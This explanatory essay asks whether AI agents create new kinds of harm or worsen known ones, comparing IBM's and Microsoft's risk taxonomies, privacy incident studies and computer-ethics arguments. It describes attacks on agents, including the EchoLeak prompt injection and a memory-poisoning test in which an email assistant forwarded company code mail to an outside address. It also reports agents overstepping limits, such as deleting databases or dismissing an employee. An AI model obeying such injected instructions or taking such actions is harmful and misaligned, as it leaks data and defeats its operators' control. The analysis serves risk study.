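# Do AI agents create new kinds of harm, or make known ones worse?

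## What is the dispute about?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions with tools and limited human involvement. Someone might ask an agent to book a trip, repair a program or answer a company's mail, and the agent then searches, writes files, fills in forms and sends messages to do it. Most agents that businesses are now adopting run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers, companies and governments have listed many ways agents could go wrong, often claiming that agents cause harms that earlier AI did not. Critics answer that most of the listed harms are misuse, bias, loss of privacy and error, which earlier AI also caused and which autonomy only makes worse.

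One entry in IBM's *AI risk atlas*, an online catalogue of the risks of machine learning, illustrates the disagreement. *Sharing IP/PI/confidential information with user risk for AI* covers agents with unrestricted access to databases and tools. (IP is intellectual property, and PI is personal information.) While carrying out a task, such an agent could store confidential material and share it with the user. For example, an insurer's agent asked to send a customer her policy might attach a folder that also holds other people's medical letters.

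On one reading, the harm is not new. Clerks put letters in the wrong envelopes long before computers, and the patient whose letter went astray has lost exactly what she would have lost then. The atlas also has an older counterpart to its page on agents, *Revealing confidential information risk for AI*, about models that repeat confidential text in their answers. IBM tagged the older page "Amplified by generative AI" and the page on agents "Amplified by agentic AI", so by its labels, generative AI made a familiar kind of leak worse and agentic AI made it worse again.

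The other reading starts from how the letters got out. A model can repeat confidential text only if someone put that text into its training data or its prompt. The insurer's agent fetched the letters from a database and sent them without an employee reading the message first. Removing every confidential line from the training data would not have prevented this leak, so someone who cares about prevention will find it odd to call the two kinds of leak the same problem.

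Both readings fit everything that happened to the letter. The argument is about what to count.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Much of the later literature leans on a description by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. Instead they name four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency they attribute to it:

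- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The insurer asked for the policy to go out and left the choice of folder to the agent.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no human in between. The agent's message reached the customer without anyone approving it.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as the number of customer requests it closes.
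- Long-term planning is the degree to which the makers designed or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead. The agent has to find the record, pick the files and then send them, and a mistake at the start carries through to the end.

Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, records what matters and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would search the internet for related works itself. WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, could do this "to some extent" in 2023. Chan and colleagues add that the user would not need to say which papers were relevant but would also be unable to, so saving that work would mean giving up control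 over the selection.

A plain chatbot scores low on directness of impact because it produces text and a person decides what to do with it. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a model wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website.

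But the people who deploy an agent can choose how directly it acts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four arrangements. In the first, a human reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, and in the third, only at critical ones such as deleting a database. In the fourth, the agent operates while a human observes and perhaps audits its actions afterwards. The same model can be used in all four, so "agent" describes a way of using a system as much as a kind of system.

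Agency in this sense differs from both autonomy and automated decision-making. Chan and colleagues count factory robots as autonomous, because they run for long periods without an operator, but not as agents, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Automated decision-making is the use of algorithms to settle things like loans or bail without a human. Chan and colleagues admit that it overlaps with agency and that many of the harms carry over, but they see two differences. An agent gets a task but no low-level instructions for it, and they are concerned with systems that make decisions in open-ended surroundings over long periods.

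Chan and colleagues also don't claim that agents are conscious or bear moral responsibility, which stays with people. They use the word "agency" to push back against the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Earlier writers had allowed that bugs limit this control, but Chan and colleagues regard agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs". They seem to mean that a system can do damage while working as its makers built it, simply because they let it choose the means. If that is right, at least some harms from agents are not just further cases of error.

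### Cause, failure mode, harm and risk

People use "risk" and "harm" loosely, which matters a good deal in this dispute. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 experts convened by Columbia University and Mozilla, defines three terms in a footnote. Hazards are the sources or causes of potential harms, harms are the undesired outcomes, and risks are the potential for such outcomes, usually including their likelihood and severity. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on software that monitors agents for unsafe behaviour, adds a link between cause and harm called the failure mode, which is the way the system goes wrong, whether or not anyone is harmed.

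A real case shows how these links differ. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and mail. The assistant was open to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An attacker could send a crafted email, and the assistant might then expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The email is the cause, the failure mode is that the assistant treats a stranger's text as a command, and the harm would be the exposure of that data. To assess its risk before the patch, a company would have had to ask how likely such an email was and how much the company could lose.

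Set beside the two IBM entries, the case looks like this:

| Case | Cause | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reveals confidential text | The text is in the training data or the prompt | The model repeats it in an answer | Confidential data gets out |
| An agent shares confidential files | The agent has wide access to databases and tools | It passes on files that the recipient should not see | Confidential data gets out |
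| EchoLeak | A stranger's email contains hidden instructions | The assistant follows them | Confidential data gets out |

The first two columns change from row to row, but the last stays the same. People can therefore disagree about whether agents bring new harms without either side getting the facts wrong. Those who look at the last column will say no, and those who look at the first two have a decent case for yes.

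Many published lists make this confusion hard to avoid by presenting causes, failure modes and harms as if they were the same kind of thing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) lists memory poisoning, biased outputs and the compromise of a company's data in one table of risks. Memory poisoning, which means planting false material in a store that an agent later consults, is a cause. A biased output is a failure mode, and compromised data is a harm that a human thief could also cause. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on training systems to foresee danger in long tasks, first sorts risks by whether they originate with the user, the environment or the agent. It then divides user risks by type of damage, such as fraud, harassment and terrorism, but environment risks by type of attack. *AgentDoG* objects more generally that existing taxonomies often use unclear or mixed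 criteria, so their labels overlap.

When a list gives harms their own column, the harms in it look fairly familiar. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a follow-up paper, lists financial loss, danger to health, damage to public information, and the waste or missed opportunity caused by an agent doing its job badly. It labels one category, compliance, legal and auditability harm, as "new". The label means that the paper added the category to an earlier version of the list to suit an open-source agent called OpenClaw, although companies were breaking rules and losing records well before then.

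This doesn't rule out new kinds of harm, because any list of harms can look familiar if its headings are broad enough. "Financial loss", for example, covers everything from pickpocketing to a market crash.

### Three positions

Chan and colleagues argue that agency can result in "unique and important harms", and they expect increasing agency to cause harms that nobody has identified yet. *The AI Agent Index* uses their four characteristics to divide the field. Agents inherit false statements, biased outputs and leaks of private data from their underlying models, and they also present "new risks that stem specifically from their agentic properties".

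François and colleagues go further and write that the move from generating text to taking actions "changes the diversity and the nature of harms". They give three reasons. An innocuous action can have bad real-world consequences, as when an agent books a hotel in an unsafe neighbourhood for someone who arrives late at night. Actions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous in sequence, like the individual steps in making an illegal drug. And an agent can combine steps in so many ways that developers can't go through every scenario in advance. They concede that automated action on someone's behalf isn't new, since programs called smart contracts have long executed agreed transactions once certain conditions hold. But they think agents have changed because they now run on generative models, which are more adaptable and less predictable.

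The injuries in these examples, such as being robbed near a badly chosen hotel, are old ones. The three reasons concern how the harm comes about and how hard it is to foresee, so they support a claim about new causes more directly than they support François and colleagues' claim about the "nature of harms". A defender could reply that, for the person who has to prevent it, a harm nobody can foresee is a different thing from one everybody expects.

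IMDA states most clearly that agents amplify existing risks. Its framework calls the new components of an agent, such as planning and tools, "new sources of risks", but adds, "The risks themselves are familiar". IMDA's reasoning is that an agent is software built on a language model and inherits the weaknesses of both. Software weaknesses include SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input. Those of language models include bias, data leakage, prompt injection and hallucination (the confident invention of falsehoods). The same weakness can show up in a different place in an agent. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a false answer, whereas an agent that hallucinates may draw up a plan that can't achieve the task. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, summarising the types of risk in the framework, lists biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to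 connected systems, which older software could also cause.

Singapore's official wording is less consistent than this suggests. The executive summary of the same framework says that agents' greater capabilities "bring forth new risks". The digital ministry's January 2026 press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, refers to "potential new risks" and gives unauthorised or erroneous actions as the example. This is probably loose drafting and not a change of mind, but it means Singapore could be quoted on either side of the dispute.

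*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call on, describes amplification as something that can increase in steps. It says that agents "amplify risks of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural harms" as their autonomy, the complexity of their goals and the range of their possible actions expand. Tools widen that range. An agent that can only look things up becomes more dangerous when it gets tools that change things, and more dangerous still when those tools work outside a constrained environment or where the stakes are high. According to the study, the structural risks, which may arise when agents substitute for human workers on a large scale, are still mostly theoretical.

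People who compile lists of agent risks object to this on practical grounds. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy for workplace agents, argues that classifications made for other systems can leave risks "unnamed and untracked". For example, an insurer whose checklist covers only what a model might say will not think to ask which folders an agent can open. That is a good reason to write a new checklist, but those who think agents make known harms worse can accept it without changing their view, because a known harm may still need a new entry.

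Others take a middle position and say that agents both create new harms and make known ones worse. The cautious version of this position classes some risks as new and others as known. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, writes in *Data protection and privacy risks* that many of the issues resemble those of other AI, but that agents could "exacerbate existing data protection issues or introduce new ones". In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with 35 participants, software developers similarly described some risks as specific to agents and others as forms that known AI risks take in agents.

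Qi and colleagues go further, arguing that the same risk can be both old and new. They say that harmful content, deception and bad advice also arise with chatbots, but that agents amplify and extend such risks "in qualitatively new ways". In their example, a prompt injection attack that may make a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code, leak company data or take irreversible actions. Similarly, harmful persuasion in a chat stays within the conversation, while an agent can act on it over many steps.

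In the same passage, however, they write that the risks are "not exclusive to agentic systems" and differ in severity, in the number of openings for an attacker and in how far a failure can spread. These are differences of degree, and whether a large enough one counts as a difference in kind depends on the test of novelty. Two people could agree on every detail of EchoLeak and still disagree about whether it was a new kind of harm.

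## What would make a harm new?

Anyone who calls a harm new is comparing it with a baseline, which may be an earlier technology or an earlier list of harms. Researchers have made such comparisons for computers in general and later for AI, and they have relied on at least four tests:

- By the observation test, a harm is new if nobody observed it in the baseline.
- By the enabler test, it is new if the technology makes it possible and doesn't merely make it more common or more severe.
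- By the analogue test, it is new if nothing older resembles it closely enough to tell people how to judge it.
- By the remedy test, it is new if existing rules and safeguards fail on it.

A harm can pass one of these tests and fail the others, and people who call a harm new often don't say which test they mean.

### Nobody had seen it before

Computer viruses pass the observation test because nobody could have recorded a case before there were computers to infect. *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (Johnson, 2001) describes someone who sits alone in a room, presses a few keys and disrupts the lives of thousands of people. The test is easy to apply, since it only requires a record of what went wrong before. Microsoft uses roughly this test in its list of agent failures, with non-agentic generative AI as the baseline.

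But almost any harm passes this test if it is described precisely enough. The first bicycle theft had no precedent, yet few people would call it a new kind of harm. The test also depends on who was keeping records. A harm may be missing from them because it could not happen or because nobody reported it, and the records look the same in both cases.

### The technology made it possible

The enabler test concerns causes, so a gap in the records doesn't settle whether a harm meets it. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the test to privacy incidents from 2012 to 2023, before AI agents were common. To identify what AI changes about privacy, they needed an account of privacy that predated modern AI. They chose legal scholar Daniel Solove's 2006 taxonomy, which sorts privacy violations without tying them to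 any particular technology.

The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In August 2023 it held 1,049 cases, of which 364 had a privacy tag. Two researchers reviewed the material linked to all 364 and excluded 21 cases that didn't involve AI and 33 that posed no privacy risk to users, which left 310. They also checked a random tenth of the untagged cases (69 of 685) and found privacy risks in 11, for a total of 321. The types of risk in those 11 had all appeared in the tagged cases, so they judged the collection complete enough.

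For each incident, the researchers then decided what AI had done to the privacy risk:

- They coded the risk as created if the capabilities or requirements of the AI were "fundamental enablers" of it. Their example is deepfake pornography, in which software puts a real person's face into sexual images.
- They coded it as exacerbated if AI was not the root cause but increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. South Korea's justice ministry, for example, tried to build a system for screening travellers from photos of over 100 million foreign visitors. Governments watched travellers long before AI, but they had little reason to gather so many photos until software could sort through them.
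- They coded everything else as not meaningfully changed. Hackers who broke into the security-camera company Verkada, for instance, took advantage of ordinary carelessness that had nothing to do with AI.

Lee and colleagues identified 12 kinds of privacy risk, and one incident could involve several of them. The totals in the last row are sums of the counts they give for each risk.

| Privacy risk | Created | Exacerbated | Not changed |
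|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (disturbing someone's solitude) | 0 | 154 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 0 | 134 | 16 |
| Exclusion (using data without notice or control) | 0 | 73 | 76 |
| Identification (linking data to a named person) | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Aggregation (combining data to infer more) | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure (improper sharing of data) | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Secondary use (using data for another purpose) | 0 | 33 | 6 |
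| Phrenology/physiognomy (inferring character from looks) | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Increased accessibility (opening data to more people) | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Distortion (spreading falsehoods about someone) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure (revealing what people conceal, such as nudity) | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecurity (careless protection of data) | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 251 | 436 | 133 |

AI created or exacerbated the privacy risk in 298 of the 321 incidents, or 92.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI meaningfully changes privacy risks, which seems fair. But the 92.8% combines "created" and "exacerbated", so it can't show that AI mostly creates new risks. Of the 820 labels in the table, about 31% are "created" and 53% are "exacerbated", which suggests that AI more often worsens known risks than creates new ones.

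Only one of the 12 categories, phrenology and physiognomy, was missing from Solove's list. It covers using AI to infer things like sexual orientation, criminality or trustworthiness from someone's face or voice. Everything else that the researchers coded as created was a new form of something already on the list. Even this category is new only to the list, since phrenology and physiognomy are old, debunked pseudosciences that Lee and colleagues warn AI could revive.

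"Created" and "exacerbated" are also hard to distinguish, even for the people who defined them. Lee and colleagues illustrate "exacerbates" with AI that can identify people in low-quality images. Yet they code all 124 identification incidents as created, because AI identifies people on a larger scale, faster, in more places and from worse images. They give similar reasons for most of the aggregation incidents. But they had said "exacerbates" means greater scale and frequency, and they grant that people picked faces out of photos and camera footage by hand before AI. Relabeling both categories as exacerbated would cut the "created" labels from 251 to 78, less than a tenth of the total.

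The researchers did not measure how often two people would agree on these verdicts, because they decided whether AI had created or exacerbated the risk by discussing each incident together. They did measure agreement on which of the 12 risks an incident involved. Two of them coded 65 incidents separately and reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

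The study also shows that a harm's absence from a set of recorded incidents is weak evidence that the harm is new. Four of Solove's categories, including blackmail, had no matching incident among the 321. Lee and colleagues point out that generative AI could fabricate the compromising material a blackmailer needs. If someone had used it that way the following year, the observation test would have counted the case as new when compared with their collection, although Solove had already listed blackmail in 2006.

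Moving all the identification incidents to "exacerbated" would probably be too harsh, because a large enough increase can make something possible that wasn't before. In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, the philosopher Walter Maner (1999) gives an example from the stock market. In 1986, traders used computers to find and trade on gaps between the price of shares and the price of futures, which are contracts to buy shares at a set time and price. According to a magazine article Maner quotes, many analysts believed that this trading accelerated a sharp fall in prices that September. Anyone could have done the arithmetic on a scratch pad, but prices would have moved before they finished, so the trade was possible only at a computer's speed.

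Johnson handles a similar case differently. Shops could always have recorded every sale, though with great trouble and expense, so she says that computers made this easier but did not create it. According to lecture slides from the University of Warwick, doing an old thing to a different extent can change its character. For example, someone who looks up a person they have just met can find far more online than they could have found offline. No numerical threshold marks when a change in extent is enough to change a thing's character, so two careful people can apply the enabler test to the same facts and disagree.

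### Nothing older resembles it

Long before anyone worried about AI agents, philosophers disagreed about whether computers raise moral problems that no other technology raises. They called this the uniqueness debate. Maner thought computers do raise such problems. He had once believed that problems computers merely aggravate also deserve special status, but he had abandoned that view by 1999. He looked for cases in which computers are essential to the problem, the problem depends on some unique property of computers, and it would not have arisen without them. He allowed a weaker version of the last condition, that the problem would not have arisen "in its present, highly altered form".

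Maner looks for such cases by trying to show that a problem has no satisfactory analogy outside computing. A satisfactory analogy has to involve a machine other than a computer and let people carry their moral intuitions over from the old case to the new one, which is how they normally deal with unfamiliar problems. Without such an analogy, Maner argues, people have to work out new values, principles and policies.

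Maner's simplest example is a hospital in Washington, D.C., whose computer system failed on 19 September 1989. The system stored the date as the number of days since 1 January 1900, in a unit of memory that could hold no number above 32,767. That day the count reached 32,768, the whole system stopped working, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time. Maner compares this with a car's mechanical odometer, which also returns to zero when it runs out of digits. He rejects the comparison because the car keeps going, and says it might be satisfactory if the engine, brakes and wheels all stopped working when the odometer rolled over.

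Maner may not have looked hard enough for analogues, though. A blown main fuse is a small fault outside any computer, and it can stop everything in a building at once. Another of his examples is a program that steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts, which comes to $6,000 a year. He thinks this is a peculiar kind of theft because no victim loses anything worth caring about. But people used to shave slivers of silver off coins and spend the coins at full value, and they got away with it for much the same reason. The main weakness of the analogue test is that someone who has failed to find an analogue can't easily show that there isn't one.

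Maner's rule that the analogue must be a machine matters even more for agents. It excludes comparisons with people, and staff used to do much of the work that businesses now give to agents. If a human clerk doesn't count as an analogue, a lot of what agents do wrong will look unprecedented.

Johnson replies that computers raise "new species of traditional moral issues" rather than new kinds of issue. Each has some new twist but always involves familiar things such as privacy, harm and responsibility, and she doubts that we could otherwise recognise it as a moral issue. Her main example is the ownership of software. Disputes over it are still about property, even though nobody before computers could have imagined that a sequence of ones and zeros might be valuable, or that someone could take a perfect copy while the owner kept the original.

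*Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017), a set of lecture notes on a textbook by the philosopher Herman Tavani, reports his warning that unique features of a technology don't imply unique ethical issues. The notes discuss an adult who used a false identity to bully a girl online until she killed herself. The internet made the abuse easier to commit and the abuser harder to trace. But one can accept both points and still hold that "bullying is bullying", and so not a new kind of harm.

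Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, are not convinced by either side. They find that none of Maner's cases is "uncontroversially unique". Maner could describe the cases more and more specifically until one had no precedent, but they object that this would make his claim "empirically unfalsifiable". They also point out that a new species might differ from its ancestors enough to need an approach of its own, or too little to matter, so calling something a new species, as Johnson does, doesn't settle whether it needs one.

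*Foundational issues in information ethics* notes that "unique" could be read much more strictly, to mean that some acts involving computers have moral qualities that no other acts have. This would be very hard to show, because existing ideas such as "obligatory" and "permissible" are supposed to cover every act already. People can say that agents cause new harms without claiming anything like this.

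### The old remedies fail

The remedy test comes closest to answering what a developer or regulator wants to know. Its usual source is Moor's 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?* Moor argues that computers give people new capabilities, and so new choices, and that often no policy covers those choices. Moor calls this gap a "policy vacuum".

Software ownership passed this test in the early days of computing. According to Johnson, patent, copyright and trade secret law already existed, but nobody could tell which applied to software. A program could be the expression of an idea, which copyright would protect. It could also be a process that changes the inside of a machine, or a series of mental steps that nobody should be able to own. She thinks there was no right answer to discover. Policy makers decided what software was when they chose to apply copyright to it, and later patents to some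 types.

Technical safeguards can fail in the same way. Federated learning, a common protection for personal data, lets a company train a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Lee and colleagues point out that someone could use it to build a program that is supposed to recognise criminals by their faces. The data would be better protected, but the program would still label people as criminals because of how they look.

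One problem with the remedy test is that its answer can change when the harm hasn't. The policy vacuum around software ownership has since been filled, so a dispute over copying a program that was new in 1970 would count as old today, although the copying is the same. Maner similarly complains that anyone who studies policy vacuums has a subject that keeps changing.

The test also depends on what people do with the remedies they have. Communications of the ACM's *Privacy in the Age of AI* describes interviews with 35 people who build AI products. In their privacy work, they mostly tried to comply with rules that weren't specific to AI, and they missed the risks that AI had added. The old rules may be unable to deal with those risks, or people may just have stopped once they had met the minimum. Many old harms also have no good remedy, so the lack of one doesn't show that a harm is new.

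### Compared with what, and how finely?

All four tests depend on the baseline. Lee and colleagues used a list from 2006, while Maner used machines other than computers. For AI agents, the obvious candidate baselines are chatbots, software in general and human employees.

Whether a harm counts as new depends on the baseline. A chatbot on its own can't send money or delete a file, so nearly everything an agent does through its tools looks new compared with a chatbot. Other software has moved money and deleted files for decades, so including it in the baseline makes the list of new harms much shorter. Adding human employees shortens the list further, since they also choose their own means, misread instructions and fall for tricks. Singapore's guidelines for agents describe the risks as familiar partly because their baseline already includes the faults of software and language models.

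Which of these baselines is correct depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company replacing a chatbot with an agent should compare the agent with the chatbot. If the agent is replacing a claims department, the company should compare it with the department's staff, who also lose files and pay the wrong customers.

The breadth of the categories matters as much. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CyLab Researchers Develop a Taxonomy for AI Privacy Risks*, Sauvik Das, one of the researchers behind the privacy study, grants that Solove's "distortion" category would cover deepfakes "at a general class". He still calls them a new category of distortion, because earlier technology couldn't take information about someone from one setting and turn it into photorealistic content in another, or at least not without a lot of effort. Both statements are true, and whether deepfakes count as new depends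 on whether one stops at "distortion" or divides it into narrower categories.

Either side can get the answer it wants by choosing how broadly to define a category of harm. Any harm looks familiar under a heading as broad as "financial loss", while every release produces a new one under a heading as narrow as "damage by this model using this tool". It seems sensible to split a category only where the two halves call for different precautions, because then the split at least helps people decide what to do. But this rule relies on the remedy test and so shares its weaknesses.

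### An agent that deletes old records

Suppose an insurer tells an agent to keep adding new claims to a database. After some months the storage is full. Nobody has told the agent what to do when this happens, but it has permission to delete records, so it deletes the oldest claims to make room. A customer later asks about an old injury and finds that the insurer no longer has her file.

Her injury is old, since people have suffered from lost records for as long as there have been records. Whether anything else about the case is new depends on the test and the baseline:

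| Test | Compared with a chatbot | Compared with ordinary software | Compared with a human clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | New: a chatbot without tools deletes nothing | Old: programs have often overwritten data | Old: clerks have thrown files away |
| Enabler | New: the agent's tools make the deletion possible | Arguable: nobody wrote a rule to delete | Old: a clerk with the same access could do it |
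| Analogue | New: bad advice is not close enough | Arguable: some recorders erase old footage | Old: a clerk empties a full cabinet |
| Remedy | New: checking the text of answers won't prevent it | Arguable: backups work, but reading the code may not | Mostly old: limits on access work, but the threat of dismissal doesn't |

The middle column is difficult. An ordinary program that adds claims to a full database would normally stop and report an error. It would delete old claims only if a programmer had instructed it to. Nobody wrote that instruction in the insurer's case, and the agent came up with the deletion as a means to its goal. That is a good reason to call the agent an enabler and not just a multiplier.

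On the other hand, the agent could delete the claims only because someone had given it permission to. With permission only to add records, it would have stopped when the disk was full, like any other program. Someone who regards the permission as the root cause will say the insurer made an old mistake when it set up its database. By Lee and colleagues' definitions, whether the harm is new depends on which of these was the root cause, and it is hard to see what further fact about the case would decide that.

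The analogue test gives a similarly mixed result. Many security cameras do almost the same thing as the agent, recording over their oldest footage when their storage fills up. But Maner would also require our moral intuitions to carry over, and they don't carry over very well. If a camera erases something important, we blame whoever chose that setting or failed to check it, but the agent had no such setting. The clerk is the better match, because he also received a vague instruction and made a bad decision about how to follow it. We would say he should have asked first. We can say that about the agent too, but only as a complaint about how somebody built it or set it up.

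A more useful test is whether existing remedies still work when an agent causes the harm. A backup restores the claims whoever deleted them, and a database that blocks deletions will block them from a clerk, a program or an agent. In an ordinary program, a careful reviewer can find the line that deletes records before it runs. Reviewing the code wouldn't have revealed the agent's plan, because the plan didn't exist until the disk was full.

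The insurer could instead test the agent beforehand, but nobody can test everything, which was true before agents too. Maner calculated that an exhaustive test of a simple form with a name, an address and a phone number would take about 10^66 cases. Programmers therefore test a few typical inputs and a few extreme ones. A full disk is an obvious extreme, and testing with one would probably have caught this deletion. Such tests would have been less likely to catch a deletion that the agent chose for a reason nobody had thought of.

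## How do published taxonomies sort agent risks into new and old?

Microsoft and IBM have published lists of agent risks that mark each entry as new or old. The lists came out in March and April 2025 and cover many of the same risks, but the two companies often give opposite labels to what looks like the same problem.

### Microsoft's 27 failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues published what the team had learned about agents in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They had interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across Microsoft that study or build agents, tried to make existing systems fail, and reviewed code and designs for weak points. They had also talked to researchers about agents that nobody had built yet, so the list includes failures they expected as well as ones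 they had seen. Each entry comes with a sample scenario, not a record of a real case. Microsoft called the list a first iteration it hoped to keep updating.

Bryan and colleagues call a failure mode novel if it is "unique to agentic AI" and nobody has observed it in generative AI without agents. They call it existing if it is "observable in other AI systems" but matters more in agents. Their definition of "novel" combines the observation test with the enabler test, since a failure unique to agents could not happen without them. The two definitions also use different baselines, generative AI for "novel" and any AI system for "existing". A failure that is common in banks' loan-scoring software but has never been seen in a chatbot would fit part of each definition.

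Ten failure modes on this list are classified as novel. Six concern security (loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity), and four concern safety (harm to users or society).

| Novel failure mode | Pillar | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Security | An attacker gives an agent new instructions or swaps its model |
| Agent injection | Security | An attacker adds malicious agents to a group, such as ten that always vote the same way |
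| Agent impersonation | Security | An attacker adds an agent that the others mistake for a trusted one |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | Security | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
| Agent flow manipulation | Security | An attacker stops, redirects or reorders the agents' work |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Security | Several agents between them produce a text that defeats a model's safeguards, so filters on the original prompt miss it |
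| Intra-agent RAI (responsible AI) issues | Safety | Agents' messages to one another contain harmful material, which a user then reads |
| Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | Safety | An agent serves some users better than others |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Safety | Staff no longer know how to do work that they have handed to agents |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Safety | An agent puts its objective ahead of people's safety |

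Ten of the 17 existing failure modes concern security. They are poisoned memory, poisoned knowledge sources, prompt injection through outside material, bypassed human approval, compromised tools, incorrect permissions, exhausted resources, poor isolation from other systems, excessive agency, and lost records of where data came from. The other seven are hallucination, misread instructions, amplified bias, agents that pose as people, users' emotional attachment to agents, poor accountability, and requests for consent that don't tell people what they are agreeing to. Bryan and colleagues attribute the increased risk in nine of the 17 to the agent's autonomy.

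Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from their models without adding anything to them. A full list would have more failures classed as existing, though nobody knows how many, so their list doesn't show that more than a third of agent failures are new.

### Do the labels fit the definition?

The weakest of the ten is probably organizational knowledge loss. Bryan and colleagues describe it as "a subset of overreliance", and for overreliance they cite a list of risks for language model applications in general. In their scenario, a company hands its financial records to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to do the accounts. The same thing could happen to a company that had outsourced its bookkeeping to an accounting firm. They also consider agents that attend meetings and deal with other agents, so that people stop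 forming the relationships the business relies on. A chatbot can't attend a meeting in someone's place, so agents are a new route to this loss, but the definition should probably still count the loss itself as existing.

Unfair allocation has a similar problem. In the scenario, an agent that manages calendars for staff around the world favours those in the United States and gives everyone else inconvenient hours. Bryan and colleagues trace this to biases in the underlying model, but bias is their first example of an existing failure. The failure isn't unique to agents, because loan-scoring software is an AI system that can also allocate unfairly, even though a chatbot has no meetings to allocate. Bryan and colleagues expect the problem in systems whose makers have not set explicit priorities, and a human secretary without such priorities can also end up favouring people in the next office.

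Agent impersonation meets the definition only because the baseline is a chatbot working alone, which has no other agents for an attacker to impersonate. In the example, an attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one by that name, and the system passes its work to the impostor. Attackers have long set up machines on computer networks that answer to a trusted name, so impersonation would not count as new if the baseline were networked software.

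Conversely, some of the failure modes classed as existing look novel. Bryan and colleagues give failures in communication between agents as an example of "novel", but they class lost data provenance as existing. In their scenario, agents drop the labels from classified data while passing it to one another, so the system shows the data to a user. They also class excessive agency as existing. In that scenario, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss him. A chatbot without tools could at most recommend the dismissal.

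Two of their scenarios end in much the same loss but get different labels. In one, a user discussing a single database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. They class this as misinterpretation, an existing failure. In the other, an agent empties a nearly full database to make room for new entries, much as the insurer's agent deleted old claims. They class this as prioritization, a novel failure. The distinction is reasonable, because chatbots misread requests all the time, whereas the second agent understood its task and chose a terrible way of doing it. But it concerns only how the agents failed, not the harm that resulted.

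Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures to occur in multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents exchange messages or act on a shared environment. Harmful messages between agents, another novel failure mode, also require more than one agent. This leaves a company that uses a single agent with three of the ten novel failure modes, which are unfair allocation, knowledge loss and prioritization. The first two fit the definition badly, so prioritization is the only one that is both relevant to a single agent and reasonably well labelled.

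The risks classed as novel aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Bryan and colleagues think prompt injection through outside material may be the most significant failure mode for agents, and they class it as existing. Their one worked example of an attack, memory poisoning, is also an existing failure. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and let it decide what to store in its memory. They sent it an email telling it to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. When ten emails about the code arrived later, the assistant forwarded four. It handled the other six without checking its memory first, so it didn't forward them. After the researchers changed its instructions to encourage it to check its memory first, it forwarded more than 80%.

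Ten emails are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the attack can work. The attack also shows that a risk labelled "existing" can depend on something new. Bryan and colleagues point out that older document-retrieval systems did not select what to store in memory, and the attack relied on the agent doing so.

### IBM's tags

IBM's atlas has three tags, which IBM first defined for generative AI. A traditional risk applies to both older and generative models. An amplified risk "might also apply to traditional models". The word "might" is odd here, because a risk has to exist already to be amplified. A specific risk is new and associated with generative AI in particular.

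In March 2025 the atlas sorted risks by where they originate, and IBM had no category for agents. By July IBM had added one, with 22 risks. The number matches the list in IBM's *AI agents* (2025), a white paper that the company's AI Ethics Board published in March. It contains 13 risks, five "challenges" and four effects on society. The board started from the risks it had already identified for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and included only what agents added to that list or made worse. It labelled 16 of the 22 entries amplified and six new:

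- An agent can make a dataset biased by changing it.
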